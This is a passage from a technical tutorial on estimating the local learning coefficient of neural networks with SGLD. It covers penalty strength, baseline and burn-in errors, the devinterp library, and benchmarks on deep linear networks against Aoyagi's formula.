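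A strong penalty can also reverse the order of two estimated coefficients when one minimum has very small curvatures and the other has none. At γ = 1, the quadratic direction with κ = 10⁻⁵ contributes 0.21, less than the 0.25 from w⁴, although its true coefficient is twice as large. Lau, Murfet and Wei say they aim to get the order of coefficients right, more than their exact values.

If the penalty is too weak, the chains can wander far from w*, where both the loss and its degeneracy may differ. Lau, Murfet and Wei plotted the paths of chains at three penalty strengths in a toy regression with 1,000 samples, and saw this happen at γ = 0.0001. At γ = 10,000, the penalty outweighed the signal from the data. They used γ = 1 for their estimates. In a network whose coefficient is unknown, a workable γ has to be found by tuning.

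### What the theorem covers

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) define the estimator on a compact (closed and bounded) neighbourhood of w*, where Watanabe's theorem applies. In their experiments they use the usual Gaussian penalty, and they acknowledge that this departs from the theory because a Gaussian does not have compact support (its density is positive everywhere).

The gap in the theory comes from removing the ball, not from the Gaussian shape of the penalty. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves the average-loss formula on sufficiently small neighbourhoods for any positive, analytic prior, and its general version includes supervised learning. A Gaussian with fixed γ is such a prior, so if a program imposed both the ball and the penalty, the average would still lead to λ(w*) as n grows.

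Lau and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that suitable penalties preserve the exponent without the ball. They don't say which penalties are suitable, and a fixed γ is not enough in general. The earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴ has coefficient 1/2 at the point w₁ = 0, w₂ = ½, but the more degenerate line w₂ = 0, with coefficient 1/4, passes at a distance of ½. The penalty multiplies the density at the nearest point of that line by exp(−γ/8), which is still 0.88 at γ = 1. With nβ = 72,000, the exact penalized average then gives an estimate of 0.24, close to the line's coefficient. At γ = 100 the factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 0.48, close to the correct value of 1/2.

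Yet for any fixed γ, even 100, the estimate tends to 1/4 as the dataset grows. The factor by which the penalty suppresses the distant line stays fixed, while that line's advantage from being more degenerate grows as (nβ)^(1/4) and eventually outweighs it. At γ = 100 this would take an nβ of order 10²¹, so the limit doesn't matter in practice, but a proof about large n must account for it. One solution is to let γ grow with n. In this example γ = (log n)² would suffice. It grows fast enough to suppress the distant line but more slowly than any power of nβ, so degenerate directions still count correctly.

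Letting γ grow slowly does not help if some other region has strictly lower loss. Suppose that the loss is lower by Δ at a distance r from w*. The density there exceeds the density at w* unless

γ > 2nβΔ/r²

which grows in proportion to nβ. A γ large enough to prevent this keeps the curvature threshold γ/(nβ) above 2Δ/r² for any amount of data. With Δ = 0.001, r = 1 and a million samples, γ has to exceed 145, and directions with curvature well below 0.002 disappear from the count. A trained network very likely has regions of lower loss somewhere, because training seldom reaches the best parameters. For these networks, an average over the whole penalized density may have little to do with the neighbourhood of w*.

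High dimension makes this worse. In a nearly flat direction, the penalty lets the parameter vary by about 1/√γ, so with d such directions the typical distance from w* is √(d/γ). For the classifier with 1.86 million weights and γ = 100, the value Lau, Murfet and Wei used, a sufficiently long chain could settle as far as 137 from w*. Keeping that distance near 1 would take a γ of about 1.9 million, which would raise the curvature threshold to about 340 with the classifier's 60,000 training images. A penalty strong enough to keep the chain in a small ball would therefore hide almost everything the estimator is supposed to measure.

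In practice, the samples stay local partly because the chain is short. In an experiment in the same paper, the loss is proportional to (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which has coefficient 1/2 along the line w₁ = 1 and 1/4 at the origin. Lau, Murfet and Wei ran chains of 5,000 steps from a point on the line and from the origin, with 1,000 samples and γ = 0.2, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates clustered around the correct value for each starting point. But the penalty at γ = 0.2 reduces the density at distance 1 by only a tenth, so exact averages with the penalty centred at each starting point would have been nearly equal. The chains gave different answers because they had not had time to mix. A longer run with the same γ could therefore give a worse estimate of the local coefficient.

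### Dependence on coordinates

The true coefficient is the same in any smooth coordinates, but the penalty depends on the coordinates because it measures Euclidean distance between weight vectors. Multiplying a weight by ten while leaving the function unchanged divides its curvature by a hundred. In the table above, this changes κ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ and reduces the direction's contribution at γ = 1 from 0.21 to 0.004. Dividing the weight by ten instead changes κ to 10⁻³ and raises the contribution to 0.49. The ReLU rescaling from earlier multiplies the weights feeding a hidden unit and divides the weights leaving it by the same factor, and the resulting changes in their contributions need not cancel.

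Transforming the penalty along with the weights would restore the original estimate, but the penalty would no longer be spherical in the new coordinates, and the user would have to choose the coordinates in which it should be. The estimate's dependence on coordinates disappears as γ/(nβ) goes to zero. At finite γ, it is small if nearly every direction is either exactly flat or has curvature far above the threshold, both before and after the change of coordinates.

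Lau and colleagues tested one such change in small ReLU networks. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by a factor α, multiplied the weights of the next layer by α, and varied α over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. To make the sampling feasible, they set a separate step scale for each layer by hand to match the rescaling. This scale multiplies both the loss gradient and the penalty's gradient in the update rule, so the penalty remained spherical in the rescaled weights. The result suggests that few directions in these networks lay near the threshold. Lau and colleagues describe the test as a check of one easy case and do not claim that the estimator is invariant in general.

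## The SGLD estimator step by step

To turn the formula for λ̂ into a number, a program has to draw parameters from the tempered posterior with the Gaussian penalty around w*. SGLD does this with steps that closely resemble training steps. The chain starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w + (ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ g] + η

Here g is the gradient at w of the average loss on a minibatch of b samples. The vector η contains one Gaussian number per parameter, drawn anew at each step with mean zero and variance ε. The term in brackets is the gradient of the log density, except that g is computed from b samples instead of all n.

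Without the noise and the pull towards w*, the update would be gradient descent with learning rate εnβ/2. For the handwritten-digit classifier with 1.86 million weights, Lau and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 60,000 images. With β = 1/log n, this gives a learning rate of 0.027, not far from the 0.01 they used to train the network.

The drift has to carry ε/2 and the noise variance ε for the two to balance at the right spread. Take a one-dimensional target with density proportional to exp(−aw²/2), whose variance is 1/a. The update becomes w ← (1 − εa/2)w + η, and the variance v of the chain stops changing when v = (1 − εa/2)² v + ε. Solving for v gives

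v = 1 / (a(1 − εa/4)),

which tends to 1/a as ε goes to zero. At any finite step size the samples spread a little too far.

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced SGLD in 2011 in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, with a step size ε that shrinks during the run. With the default settings of *sampler.SGLD* in the R package BayesFluxR, ε falls as t^(−0.55), so step 10,000 is about 160 times smaller than the first. The minibatch error in a step has variance proportional to ε², while the injected noise has variance ε, so the minibatch error becomes negligible as ε shrinks. Lau and colleagues keep ε constant and add the pull towards w*. Their chain doesn't slow down, but extending the run no longer removes the errors due to the step size.

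### The procedure

The whole estimator fits in a short program.

```
inputs: w*, the n training samples, b, nβ, γ, ε,
        number of chains C, burn-in steps B, draws T

baseline ← average loss of w* over all n samples
for each chain c from 1 to C:
    w ← w*
    for t from 1 to B + T:
        take the next minibatch of b samples
        loss ← average loss of w on the minibatch
        g ← gradient of that loss at w
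        if t > B: record loss
        η ← Gaussian vector, variance ε per entry
        w ← w + (ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ g] + η
    λ̂_c ← nβ (mean of the recorded losses − baseline)
return the mean of the λ̂_c, and their spread
```

Lau and colleagues' pseudocode describes a single chain with no burn-in step, so its average includes the first reading, which is the loss at w*. In their guidance on using the estimator, however, they recommend discarding the early readings.

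The loss has to be averaged over the minibatch of b examples, because summing it makes the gradient b times too large. It also has to be the plain negative log-likelihood. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on large weights but left that penalty out of the sampler's loss. As a result, the trained weights are not exactly at a minimum of the sampler's loss.

### A run by hand

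Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is 0.3 + 0.45w², so w* = 0 and the curvature κ is 0.9. Let nβ = 100, which corresponds to about 650 samples at β = 1/log n, and let γ = 10 and ε = 0.0025. To keep the arithmetic short, assume every minibatch has the same loss function. The gradient is 0.9w, so the bracket in the update equals −10w − 90w = −100w. Multiplying by ε/2 gives a drift of −0.125w, and the noise has standard deviation 0.05.

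If the random number generator returns the standard normal values 1.2, 0.7, 1.5, −0.6, 0.4, −2.1 and −1.0, the chain runs as follows.

| t | w | Loss | nβ × excess loss | Drift | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3000 | 0 | 0 | +0.060 |
| 2 | 0.0600 | 0.3016 | 0.162 | −0.0075 | +0.035 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.3034 | 0.345 | −0.0109 | +0.075 |
| 4 | 0.1516 | 0.3103 | 1.034 | −0.0189 | −0.030 |
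| 5 | 0.1026 | 0.3047 | 0.474 | −0.0128 | +0.020 |
| 6 | 0.1098 | 0.3054 | 0.542 | −0.0137 | −0.105 |
| 7 | −0.0089 | 0.3000 | 0.004 | +0.0011 | −0.050 |
| 8 | −0.0578 | 0.3015 | 0.150 | | |

Discarding the first three readings as burn-in leaves five losses with a mean of 0.3044. Subtracting the baseline of 0.3 and multiplying by 100 gives λ̂ = 0.44. Averaging all eight readings would have given 0.34, because the chain starts at the bottom of the bowl and takes time to reach higher losses.

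The true coefficient is 0.5. The penalty lowers the exact average to 0.45, and the finite step size raises the chain's long-run average to 0.48. The five draws gave nearly 0.45 by luck, since an average of so few is typically off by several tenths. Successive draws are also correlated, so seven or eight of them carry only as much information as one independent draw. After 10,000 draws the standard error would be about 0.02, and the remaining difference from 0.5 would come from the penalty and the step size.

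In this example, the average reading after k updates is 0.48(1 − 0.766^k). It comes within 1% of its limit after 18 updates, so a burn-in of three updates was much too short.

### What minibatches save

With 60,000 images and minibatches of 512, a full gradient takes 117 times as much computation as a minibatch gradient. The minibatch gradient is correct on average, but its random error adds noise on top of η. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) notes that the sampler therefore loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

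They tested the practical effect on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which computes full gradients and accepts or rejects each step to correct the step-size error. Both samplers started from the same true parameter with the same step size, 10⁻⁵, and SGLD used batches of 32. The two estimates agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD's computational advantage grew with the dataset. At 100,000 samples, a full gradient uses 3,125 times as many samples as a batch of 32.

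The test favored minibatches, though, because the true network generated the labels without noise. Every sample therefore has zero gradient at w*, and the minibatch error vanishes there. In a network trained on text, individual samples have large gradients that cancel only when averaged over the full dataset, so the agreement seen on the small network may not hold.

Estimating the loss at each step takes almost no extra computation, because backpropagation already computes the minibatch loss on the way to the gradient. Lau and colleagues reuse that number as an estimate of L_n(w). If the batch is freshly drawn at random, the estimate is unbiased, because the batch has not yet influenced w, but it is noisy. Suppose losses on individual samples have a standard deviation of 1, n is a million and b is 500. One estimate then has a standard error of 0.045, which becomes about 3,200 after multiplication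 by nβ ≈ 72,000. Averaging 5,000 independent estimates reduces this to about 46. Computing the full loss instead would remove the noise, but would take 2,000 minibatch forward passes each time.

Lau and colleagues also save the work of drawing random batches by shuffling the dataset once, cutting it into consecutive batches and going through them in order. This also reduces the noise from batch sampling in the average loss. If w were fixed, the batch losses over one complete pass would average to exactly L_n(w), because each sample would count once. Since w moves only a little during a pass, much of the difference between easy and hard batches still cancels. In their largest deep linear networks, a pass took 2,000 steps and the estimate used the last 5,000 readings, or two and a half passes, so the cancellation was incomplete. A chain of a few hundred steps on a large dataset never completes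 a pass and benefits much less.

The drawback is that the batches are no longer independent. The gradient errors recur in the same order on every pass, and from the second pass on, w has already taken a step to reduce the loss on each batch before that batch is used to measure the loss. This biases the measured loss downwards, probably very slightly when there are thousands of batches.

### The baseline

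Any error in L_n(w*) is multiplied by nβ in the estimate. With n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, a baseline that is too low by 0.001 raises λ̂ by 72. Drawing more SGLD samples does not reduce this error. If all the chains share the baseline, the error shifts their estimates equally, so close agreement between them is no evidence against it.

The table gives typical errors when the losses of individual samples at w* have a standard deviation of 1 and batches contain 500 samples.

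| Baseline from | Error in L_n(w*) | Error in λ̂ at nβ = 72,000 | Error in λ̂ at nβ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first batch only | 0.045 | 3,200 | 1.3 |
| ten batches | 0.014 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| all million samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first batch is harder than average, the baseline is too high and the estimate can be negative. Lau and colleagues' pseudocode computes the baseline on the full dataset. In this example, that takes 2,000 forward passes with no gradients, which adds less than 4% to the computation for a chain of 50,000 steps. The program computes the baseline once for all chains.

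A single batch gives an accurate estimate of the loss at w* if the loss there is nearly equal across samples. This is true of a classifier that fits every training image, because its losses are all close to zero, and of a network that generated its own labels without noise, because its loss is the same on every sample. A language model's loss varies widely from one text to another, so whether to use a single batch matters a great deal.

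Even a full-data baseline can mismatch the readings if the chain uses only part of the data. With 200 readings on batches of 500, the chain uses 100,000 of the million samples, and the difference between that subset and the full data shifts λ̂ by roughly 200. Evaluating w* on the same batches as the chain would cancel most of this difference, because a batch that raises the loss at one parameter also raises it at the other. This requires one extra forward pass per reading.

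### Burn-in and the number of chains

Burn-in takes longest in the flattest directions that still contribute. When the steps are small and the loss is quadratic, the contribution of a direction with curvature κ after k steps has reached a fraction

1 − exp(−ε(nβκ + γ)k)

of its final value. For deep linear networks with around 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ = 1, a million samples and chains of 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90% of each chain. By this formula, a direction with curvature 1 settles well within the 45,000 discarded steps. A direction with curvature 0.01 has reached only about half of its contribution by then.

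In practice nobody knows the curvatures, so users look at the trace of the minibatch loss instead. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. In the example with a million samples, a rise of 0.001 adds 72 to λ̂ but is much smaller than the batch-to-batch noise of 0.045, so users need to smooth the trace heavily to see it.

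Most users run several chains from the same w*, with different random noise, and average the results. The chains can run in parallel, and the spread of their results gives a rough standard error. Lau and colleagues ran four chains of 400 steps for the digit classifier, partly to check that the estimate was stable. A comment on the forum post *interpreting complexity* says that poor settings make the estimates vary significantly between chains.

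But each chain needs its own burn-in. Splitting one chain of 50,000 steps into four of 12,500 would leave no usable draws if burn-in takes 45,000. A small standard error across chains also doesn't prove that burn-in is over, because chains that all start at w* can all be equally far from settling. In the one-parameter example, suppose we run a thousand chains of eight steps and discard the first three steps of each. Single chains would differ by several tenths, but their average would be about 0.34, well below the long-run value of 0.48, with a standard error of only 0.01. However, short chains do keep the samples closer to w*.

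### Computational cost

An SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step with the same batch size. The program also has to generate one Gaussian number per parameter and keep a copy of w* in memory. Lau and colleagues' experiments give an idea of the total compute.

| Network | Training steps | Sampling steps for one estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million weights | about 23,500 | 1,600 | 7% |
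| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million weights | 50,000 | at least 4,000 | at least 8% |
| ResNet18 image classifier | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Deep linear networks, around 100 million weights | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% |

Counting steps understates the computation for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, because the sampler used batches of 2,048 images and training used batches of 512. One estimate processed 40% as many images as the whole training run. Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient every 1,000 training steps, so tracking it through training required processing about twelve times as many images as the training itself. Each deep linear network experiment, however, took under 15 minutes on one A100 GPU.

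For the digit classifier, 1,600 steps with batches of 512 take about 14 passes over the training images. With full gradients, the same number of steps would take 1,600 passes, eight times the 200 used in training. Each step would be more accurate, but neighbouring draws would still be correlated, so the sampler would need a comparable number of draws.

Finding workable settings adds to these figures, though Lau and colleagues report that their own search did not significantly change the total.

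### The devinterp library

Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to neural networks, maintains devinterp, an open-source Python library that runs this procedure. In version 2.0, described in Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2026), the function llc() takes a model and a dataset, runs the chains, and returns the estimate from each chain, their mean, and the loss trace. The quick-start example uses ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, four chains and 200 draws per chain. For any large dataset, this nβ is far below n/log n.

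The new version takes as input a next-token language model and text sequences of equal length. Users can supply their own loss function, and a lower-level routine accepts other kinds of evaluation. Users also list the datasets on which to record losses and can set how many batches to evaluate per draw, so the recorded losses need not come from the batch used to compute the gradient. The library stores the loss of every token, so a user can sample once and compute the coefficient and other statistics afterwards.

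Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package* documents the SGLD update for the interface before version 2.0. It uses the same convention as here, with ε named "lr" and an optional weight-decay term. The defaults are ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, so by default there is no pull towards w*. According to Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, the sampling function defaults to ten chains of 100 draws, with one step between draws and no burn-in. It issues a warning whenever the burn-in is shorter than the number of draws, so the default settings trigger it.

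In the same documentation, "temperature" means the product nβ, and its default is b/log b, where b is the batch size. The theory has n in place of b. For batches of 500 the default is about 80, even if the dataset contains a million samples. In their description of *DevInterp* version 1.2.0, Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) caution that estimating the coefficient is "more of an art than a science."

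Unless the user passes a value for the baseline loss at w*, the older sampling function estimates it from as many batches as there are chains, ten by default. With batches of 500 and a standard deviation of 1 in the loss between samples, the resulting error in λ̂ is about 1 at the default nβ of 80 and about 1,000 if the user raises nβ to 72,000. Passing in the loss of w* on the full dataset removes this error.

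## Tests against models with known coefficients

Chains that agree with one another can all be wrong. To find out whether the SGLD estimator returns the right number, one has to run it on a model whose local learning coefficient mathematicians have already worked out. Deep linear networks (DLNs) are the largest such models, and the closest to the networks people train in practice. A DLN has N layers, each of them a matrix, with no nonlinearity in between:

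y = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x

A deep linear network computes the same function as the single matrix W_N ⋯ W₁, but its loss is more complicated. Many lists of matrices have the same product, and the lists whose product is a given target matrix B form a set with intersecting branches. With one layer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note, this set is a single point where the loss has positive curvature in every direction, but with two or more layers the set is degenerate. Because the network can reproduce B exactly, relatively finite variance holds automatically.

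### Aoyagi's formula

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for DLNs of any depth and width. It gives the lowest local coefficient among all the parameters that reproduce B, which singular learning theory calls the global learning coefficient. Write h₀ for the number of inputs, h₁ to h_N for the widths of the layers' outputs, r for the rank of B, and Δ_i = h_i − r for the spare width at position i. The formula uses only the narrowest positions. One picks ℓ + 1 of them, with spare widths that add up to D, such that

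- every Δ in the chosen set is smaller than every Δ outside it;
- D is at least ℓ times the largest Δ in the set;
- D is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside the set.

Then, in the form in which Furman and Lau restate the theorem,

λ = r(h₀ + h_N − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)D²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ Δ_iΔ_j

where the last sum runs over all pairs in the chosen set, and a = D − ℓ(⌈D/ℓ⌉ − 1), with ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up. The first term is half the number of independent entries in a matrix of rank r. The other terms are the price of the spare width.

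If all widths equal h, every position belongs to the set, ℓ = N, and with Δ = h − r the formula shrinks to

λ = r(2h − r)/2 + [(N + 1)Δ² + a(N − a)]/(4N).

Aoyagi's theorem also gives the multiplicity, m = a(ℓ − a) + 1. The values below are for a target of rank 25 and layers of width 50.

| Layers N | Parameters d | d/2 | Lowest λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,172 | 2 |
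| 5 | 12,500 | 6,250 | 1,125 | 1 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 1,110 | 26 |
| 25 | 62,500 | 31,250 | 1,100 | 1 |

Adding layers adds parameters but lowers the coefficient until the depth reaches the spare width, after which the coefficient stays constant. Furman and Lau found the same downward trend when they evaluated the formula for random networks with up to 800 hidden layers. The multiplicity can be large, but it causes little error here. To leading order, m = 26 lowers the exact average by about 2 out of 1,110 at nβ = 72,000.

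### A two-layer network by hand

The smallest interesting case has two layers, each a 2×2 matrix, and a target of zero. There are 8 parameters, so d/2 = 4. With r = 0, every Δ is 2, so ℓ = 2, D = 6 and a = 2. The formula gives 0 + 0 − 36/8 + 12/2 = 1.5.

That is the lowest coefficient in the network, but some perfect parameters have a higher one. Suppose W₁ is the identity and W₂ is zero. Any matrix close to the identity is invertible, so near this point the product W₂W₁ is zero only if W₂ is zero. The loss rises quadratically in the four entries of W₂ and is flat along the four entries of W₁, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

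Near the point where both matrices are zero, the loss is of fourth order in the weights, so its Hessian at that point is zero and doesn't determine the coefficient. But pairs of rank-one matrices whose product is zero exist arbitrarily close to this point. In such a pair, W₁ has three free parameters, as any 2×2 matrix of rank one does. W₂ has two, because it must send the one direction that W₁ produces to zero. These pairs form a five-dimensional branch in the eight-dimensional space, and the loss rises quadratically in the three remaining directions, so the coefficient on the branch is 3/2. Every ball around the zero point contains part of the branch, and the smallest exponent in a ball dominates, so the coefficient at zero can't exceed 3/2. By Aoyagi's formula, it can't be lower either.

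So two parameters of the same network have coefficients of 2 and 1.5, even though both compute the same function with zero loss. A working estimator has to produce a different estimate for each.

### The first tests

In the earliest tests, Lau, Murfet and Wei used two-parameter models rather than DLNs. The models predict y as x times a product of powers of w₁ and w₂. The true y was pure noise with variance 1/4. They drew 1,000 samples, started at w₁ = w₂ = 0, and ran full-batch SGLD for 10,000 steps with ε = 0.0005 and γ = 1. For comparison, they ran the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard MCMC method that uses full gradients and automatically sets the length of its moves. They repeated everything ten times with fresh data. The table gives the mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

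| Prediction | True λ | No-U-Turn sampler | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁x | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |
| w₂x | 0.50 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| w₁w₂²x | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w₁w₂³x | 0.17 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |

The averages put the models in the right order, which was the stated aim, but all eight are too low. The theory predicts this for the two regular models, where the singular fluctuation ν is 1/2 and, with 1,000 samples, the shift of ν/log n lowers the average to 0.43. For w₁w₂²x, the small sample again explains part of the gap, since nβ is only 145 and the exact average of the population loss over the square between −1 and 1 would be 0.22, but SGLD's 0.14 is well below that. Lau, Murfet and Wei saw from the sampling paths that the No-U-Turn sampler explored the posterior better than SGLD, though SGLD moved along the most degenerate direction. Their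 other two-parameter test, described earlier, also gave the right order.

When Furman and Lau studied the question of scale in 2024, they pointed out that two-parameter models are much smaller than neural networks.

### Networks with up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks in six size classes. For each network, they drew the depth and widths from a range and filled the matrices with standard normal entries. With probability one half, they then reduced each matrix to a random rank to make the parameters more realistic. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's outputs, without added noise. In every run, they used batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and discarded the first 90% of the chain. They tuned the remaining hyperparameters once per class.

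| Size class | Layers | Widths | ε | Steps | n | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10K | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1M | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

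They compared the estimates with Aoyagi's values in scatter plots and histograms of the relative error, and concluded that the estimator is accurate in every class. They give no average error per class. Some chains diverged and are missing from the results. The available computing power also limited the number of runs, so the count of 54 in the largest class can't be read as a failure rate.

In a second round, they trained each network for 50,000 steps of SGD, with learning rate 0.01 and momentum 0.9, and estimated the coefficient at the final weights rather than at an exact minimum of the population loss. The estimates still agreed with the known coefficients. This round matters more for practice than the first, since nobody who studies a trained network starts from an exact minimum. Lau and colleagues report the same kind of test in the published version of their paper.

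A third experiment tracked the estimate through training. The network had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width, and it started from very small weights. Training from such weights passes close to a series of saddle points, where the network computes matrices of rank 0 through 5 in turn. Before each estimate, Furman and Lau relabelled the data with the network's current outputs, so that the current weights were a global minimum. Each drop in the training loss came with a rise in the estimate, which they take as a sign that the estimator detects changes in the network's internal structure.

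It probably does, but the exact coefficient is not what changed. If the hidden layers have more than ten units, Aoyagi's formula gives

r(10 − r)/2 + (5 − r)²/2 = 12.5

at every rank r. The number of directions with positive curvature does change. At a saddle of rank r it is r(10 − r), and half of that is 0, 4.5, 8, 10.5, 12 and 12.5 as r goes from 0 to 5. The chains had only 100 steps, with ε = 10⁻⁶, so they had no time to feel the directions without curvature. What rose was most likely the soft count of curved directions.

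### Rescaling a ReLU network

Furman and Lau's rescaling test, described earlier, checks a property that the exact coefficient has in every network, even when its value is unknown. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues used the same ReLU symmetry to discredit several Hessian-based measures of flatness. The SGLD estimate passed Furman and Lau's test, but with the help of step scales set by hand.

If each scale is the square of the factor applied to the layer, the gradient steps and the noise are the same as in the original network, apart from a change of units, and only the pull towards w* can differ. The test therefore does not show that SGLD copes with badly scaled weights. Furman and Lau point out that in practice nobody knows the right scales in advance.

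### A comparison with the wrong number

The DLN tests are flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient in the network, whereas the sampler measures the coefficient at the parameter where it starts. Furman and Lau acknowledged this, writing that they expected the two values to be close but could not be certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland later made the same point about the tests of Lau and colleagues: for a randomly generated parameter, the formula gives only a lower bound on the correct value.

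The bound is exact if every matrix has full rank, but it may not be if some have reduced rank. Suppose that in the ten-layer network of width 50 from the table above, one matrix has rank 25 and the other nine are invertible. Given those nine, only one value of the singular matrix makes the product equal the target. This imposes 2,500 conditions, one for each entry of the matrix, so the coefficient at this parameter is 1,250, whereas the formula gives 1,110. Compared with the formula, a correct estimate would appear 13% too high, and an 11% underestimate would go unnoticed. The gap is wider when the target has rank zero, as in the 2×2 example, where the coefficient is 2 and the formula gives 1.5.

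Since each matrix had a 50% chance of having its rank reduced, few of the deeper networks avoided the problem, though the gap may be smaller than in this example when several matrices are singular. A ten per cent discrepancy is hard to see on a plot whose logarithmic axes span several orders of magnitude. The tests therefore show that the estimator gets the coefficient roughly right in networks of up to 100 million parameters, where d/2 would be wrong by a large factor, but they can't establish that it is accurate to within a few per cent.

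### A benchmark with the right number

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark in which the exact coefficient at the starting point is known. It uses a 2024 paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi on the set of matrix lists with a given product. That paper's main tool is the rank pattern, a table of the ranks of all products of consecutive layers (W₁, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and so on). Two parameters have the same pattern exactly when invertible changes of basis at the inputs, between the layers and at the outputs turn one into the other. These changes are smooth and have smooth inverses, so parameters with the same pattern have the same local coefficient.

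To get the coefficient from a pattern, one finds the maximal patterns above it. These have the same overall rank r and ranks at least as high everywhere else, and they cannot be increased further. Each corresponds to a branch of the zero-loss set that passes through the parameter. The coefficient is half the number of conditions defining the largest branch. In the 2×2 network with target zero, the maximal patterns have ranks (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for W₁ and W₂, and their branches have 4, 3 and 4 conditions. The zero parameter lies on all three branches, so its coefficient is 3/2. The parameter with an invertible W₁ lies only on the first, so its coefficient is 4/2.

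The benchmark has two sorts of starting point, both in networks whose layers all have equal width.

*Special parameters* are the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland choose a rank r between 0 and half the width, then make every layer copy the first r coordinates and set the rest to zero. At these parameters, the local coefficient equals the global one, which Aoyagi's formula gives directly.

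*Generic parameters* come from layers that each copy a random number of coordinates in shuffled order, and they are less degenerate on average. A program has to find all their maximal patterns by solving a series of integer optimization problems, one for each pattern. The number of patterns grows so fast with depth and width that Hitchcock and Hoogland had to stop at networks of about 10,000 parameters, with 2 to 5 layers of width 5 to 50.

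In this form the layers contain only zeros and ones. A random change of basis makes them look more like real weights. It consists of two random rotations with a mild stretching in between. The stretching factors lie between 0.61 and 1.65, which keeps the entries from becoming large enough to disrupt the sampler. The change of basis preserves the rank pattern and therefore the coefficient.

The special parameters come from four classes of network, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters and nearly the same depths and widths as in Furman and Lau's tests. Each class has 100 random problems. The settings also follow the earlier work: a million samples, batches of 500, γ = 1, β = 1/log n, and one chain of 50,000 steps, of which only the last 5,000 count. Hitchcock and Hoogland vary the step size to see how sensitive each sampler is to it.

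The experiments take the baseline loss at w* from the first minibatch alone, which is risky. This is harmless if the labels are free of noise, but the description of the data includes Gaussian noise in each output. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the baseline error shifts the estimate by about 145,000σ² in a network of width 1,000. A ten-layer network of that width with a target of rank 250 has a coefficient of about 373,000, so the error would be well under one per cent at σ = 0.1 but nearly 40% at σ = 1. This error would affect all samplers alike, so it would make them harder to compare without favouring any.

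### How plain SGLD did

At special parameters, plain SGLD can be right on average, but only at step sizes where some runs diverge. In the class with 10 million parameters, its mean relative error is close to zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes diverged and returned no estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland found the same pattern in the other classes. Because the mean leaves out the diverged runs, it describes only the networks for which that step size happened to be safe.

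Choosing a step size is even harder for a trained network, because finding the one with the smallest error requires knowing the true coefficient. Two of the four other samplers in the benchmark, both adaptive, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

Many users only need to know which of two coefficients is larger, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often a pair of estimates came out in the right order. In the larger networks, SGLD ordered pairs correctly less often than the two adaptive samplers did, and it again had fewer usable step sizes.

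The small networks allow a direct comparison of generic and special starting parameters, since both were tested with the same architectures and the same SGLD step size. SGLD was accurate at generic parameters, but its estimates at special parameters were too low and more scattered. Raising the step size did not help much and made more runs fail.

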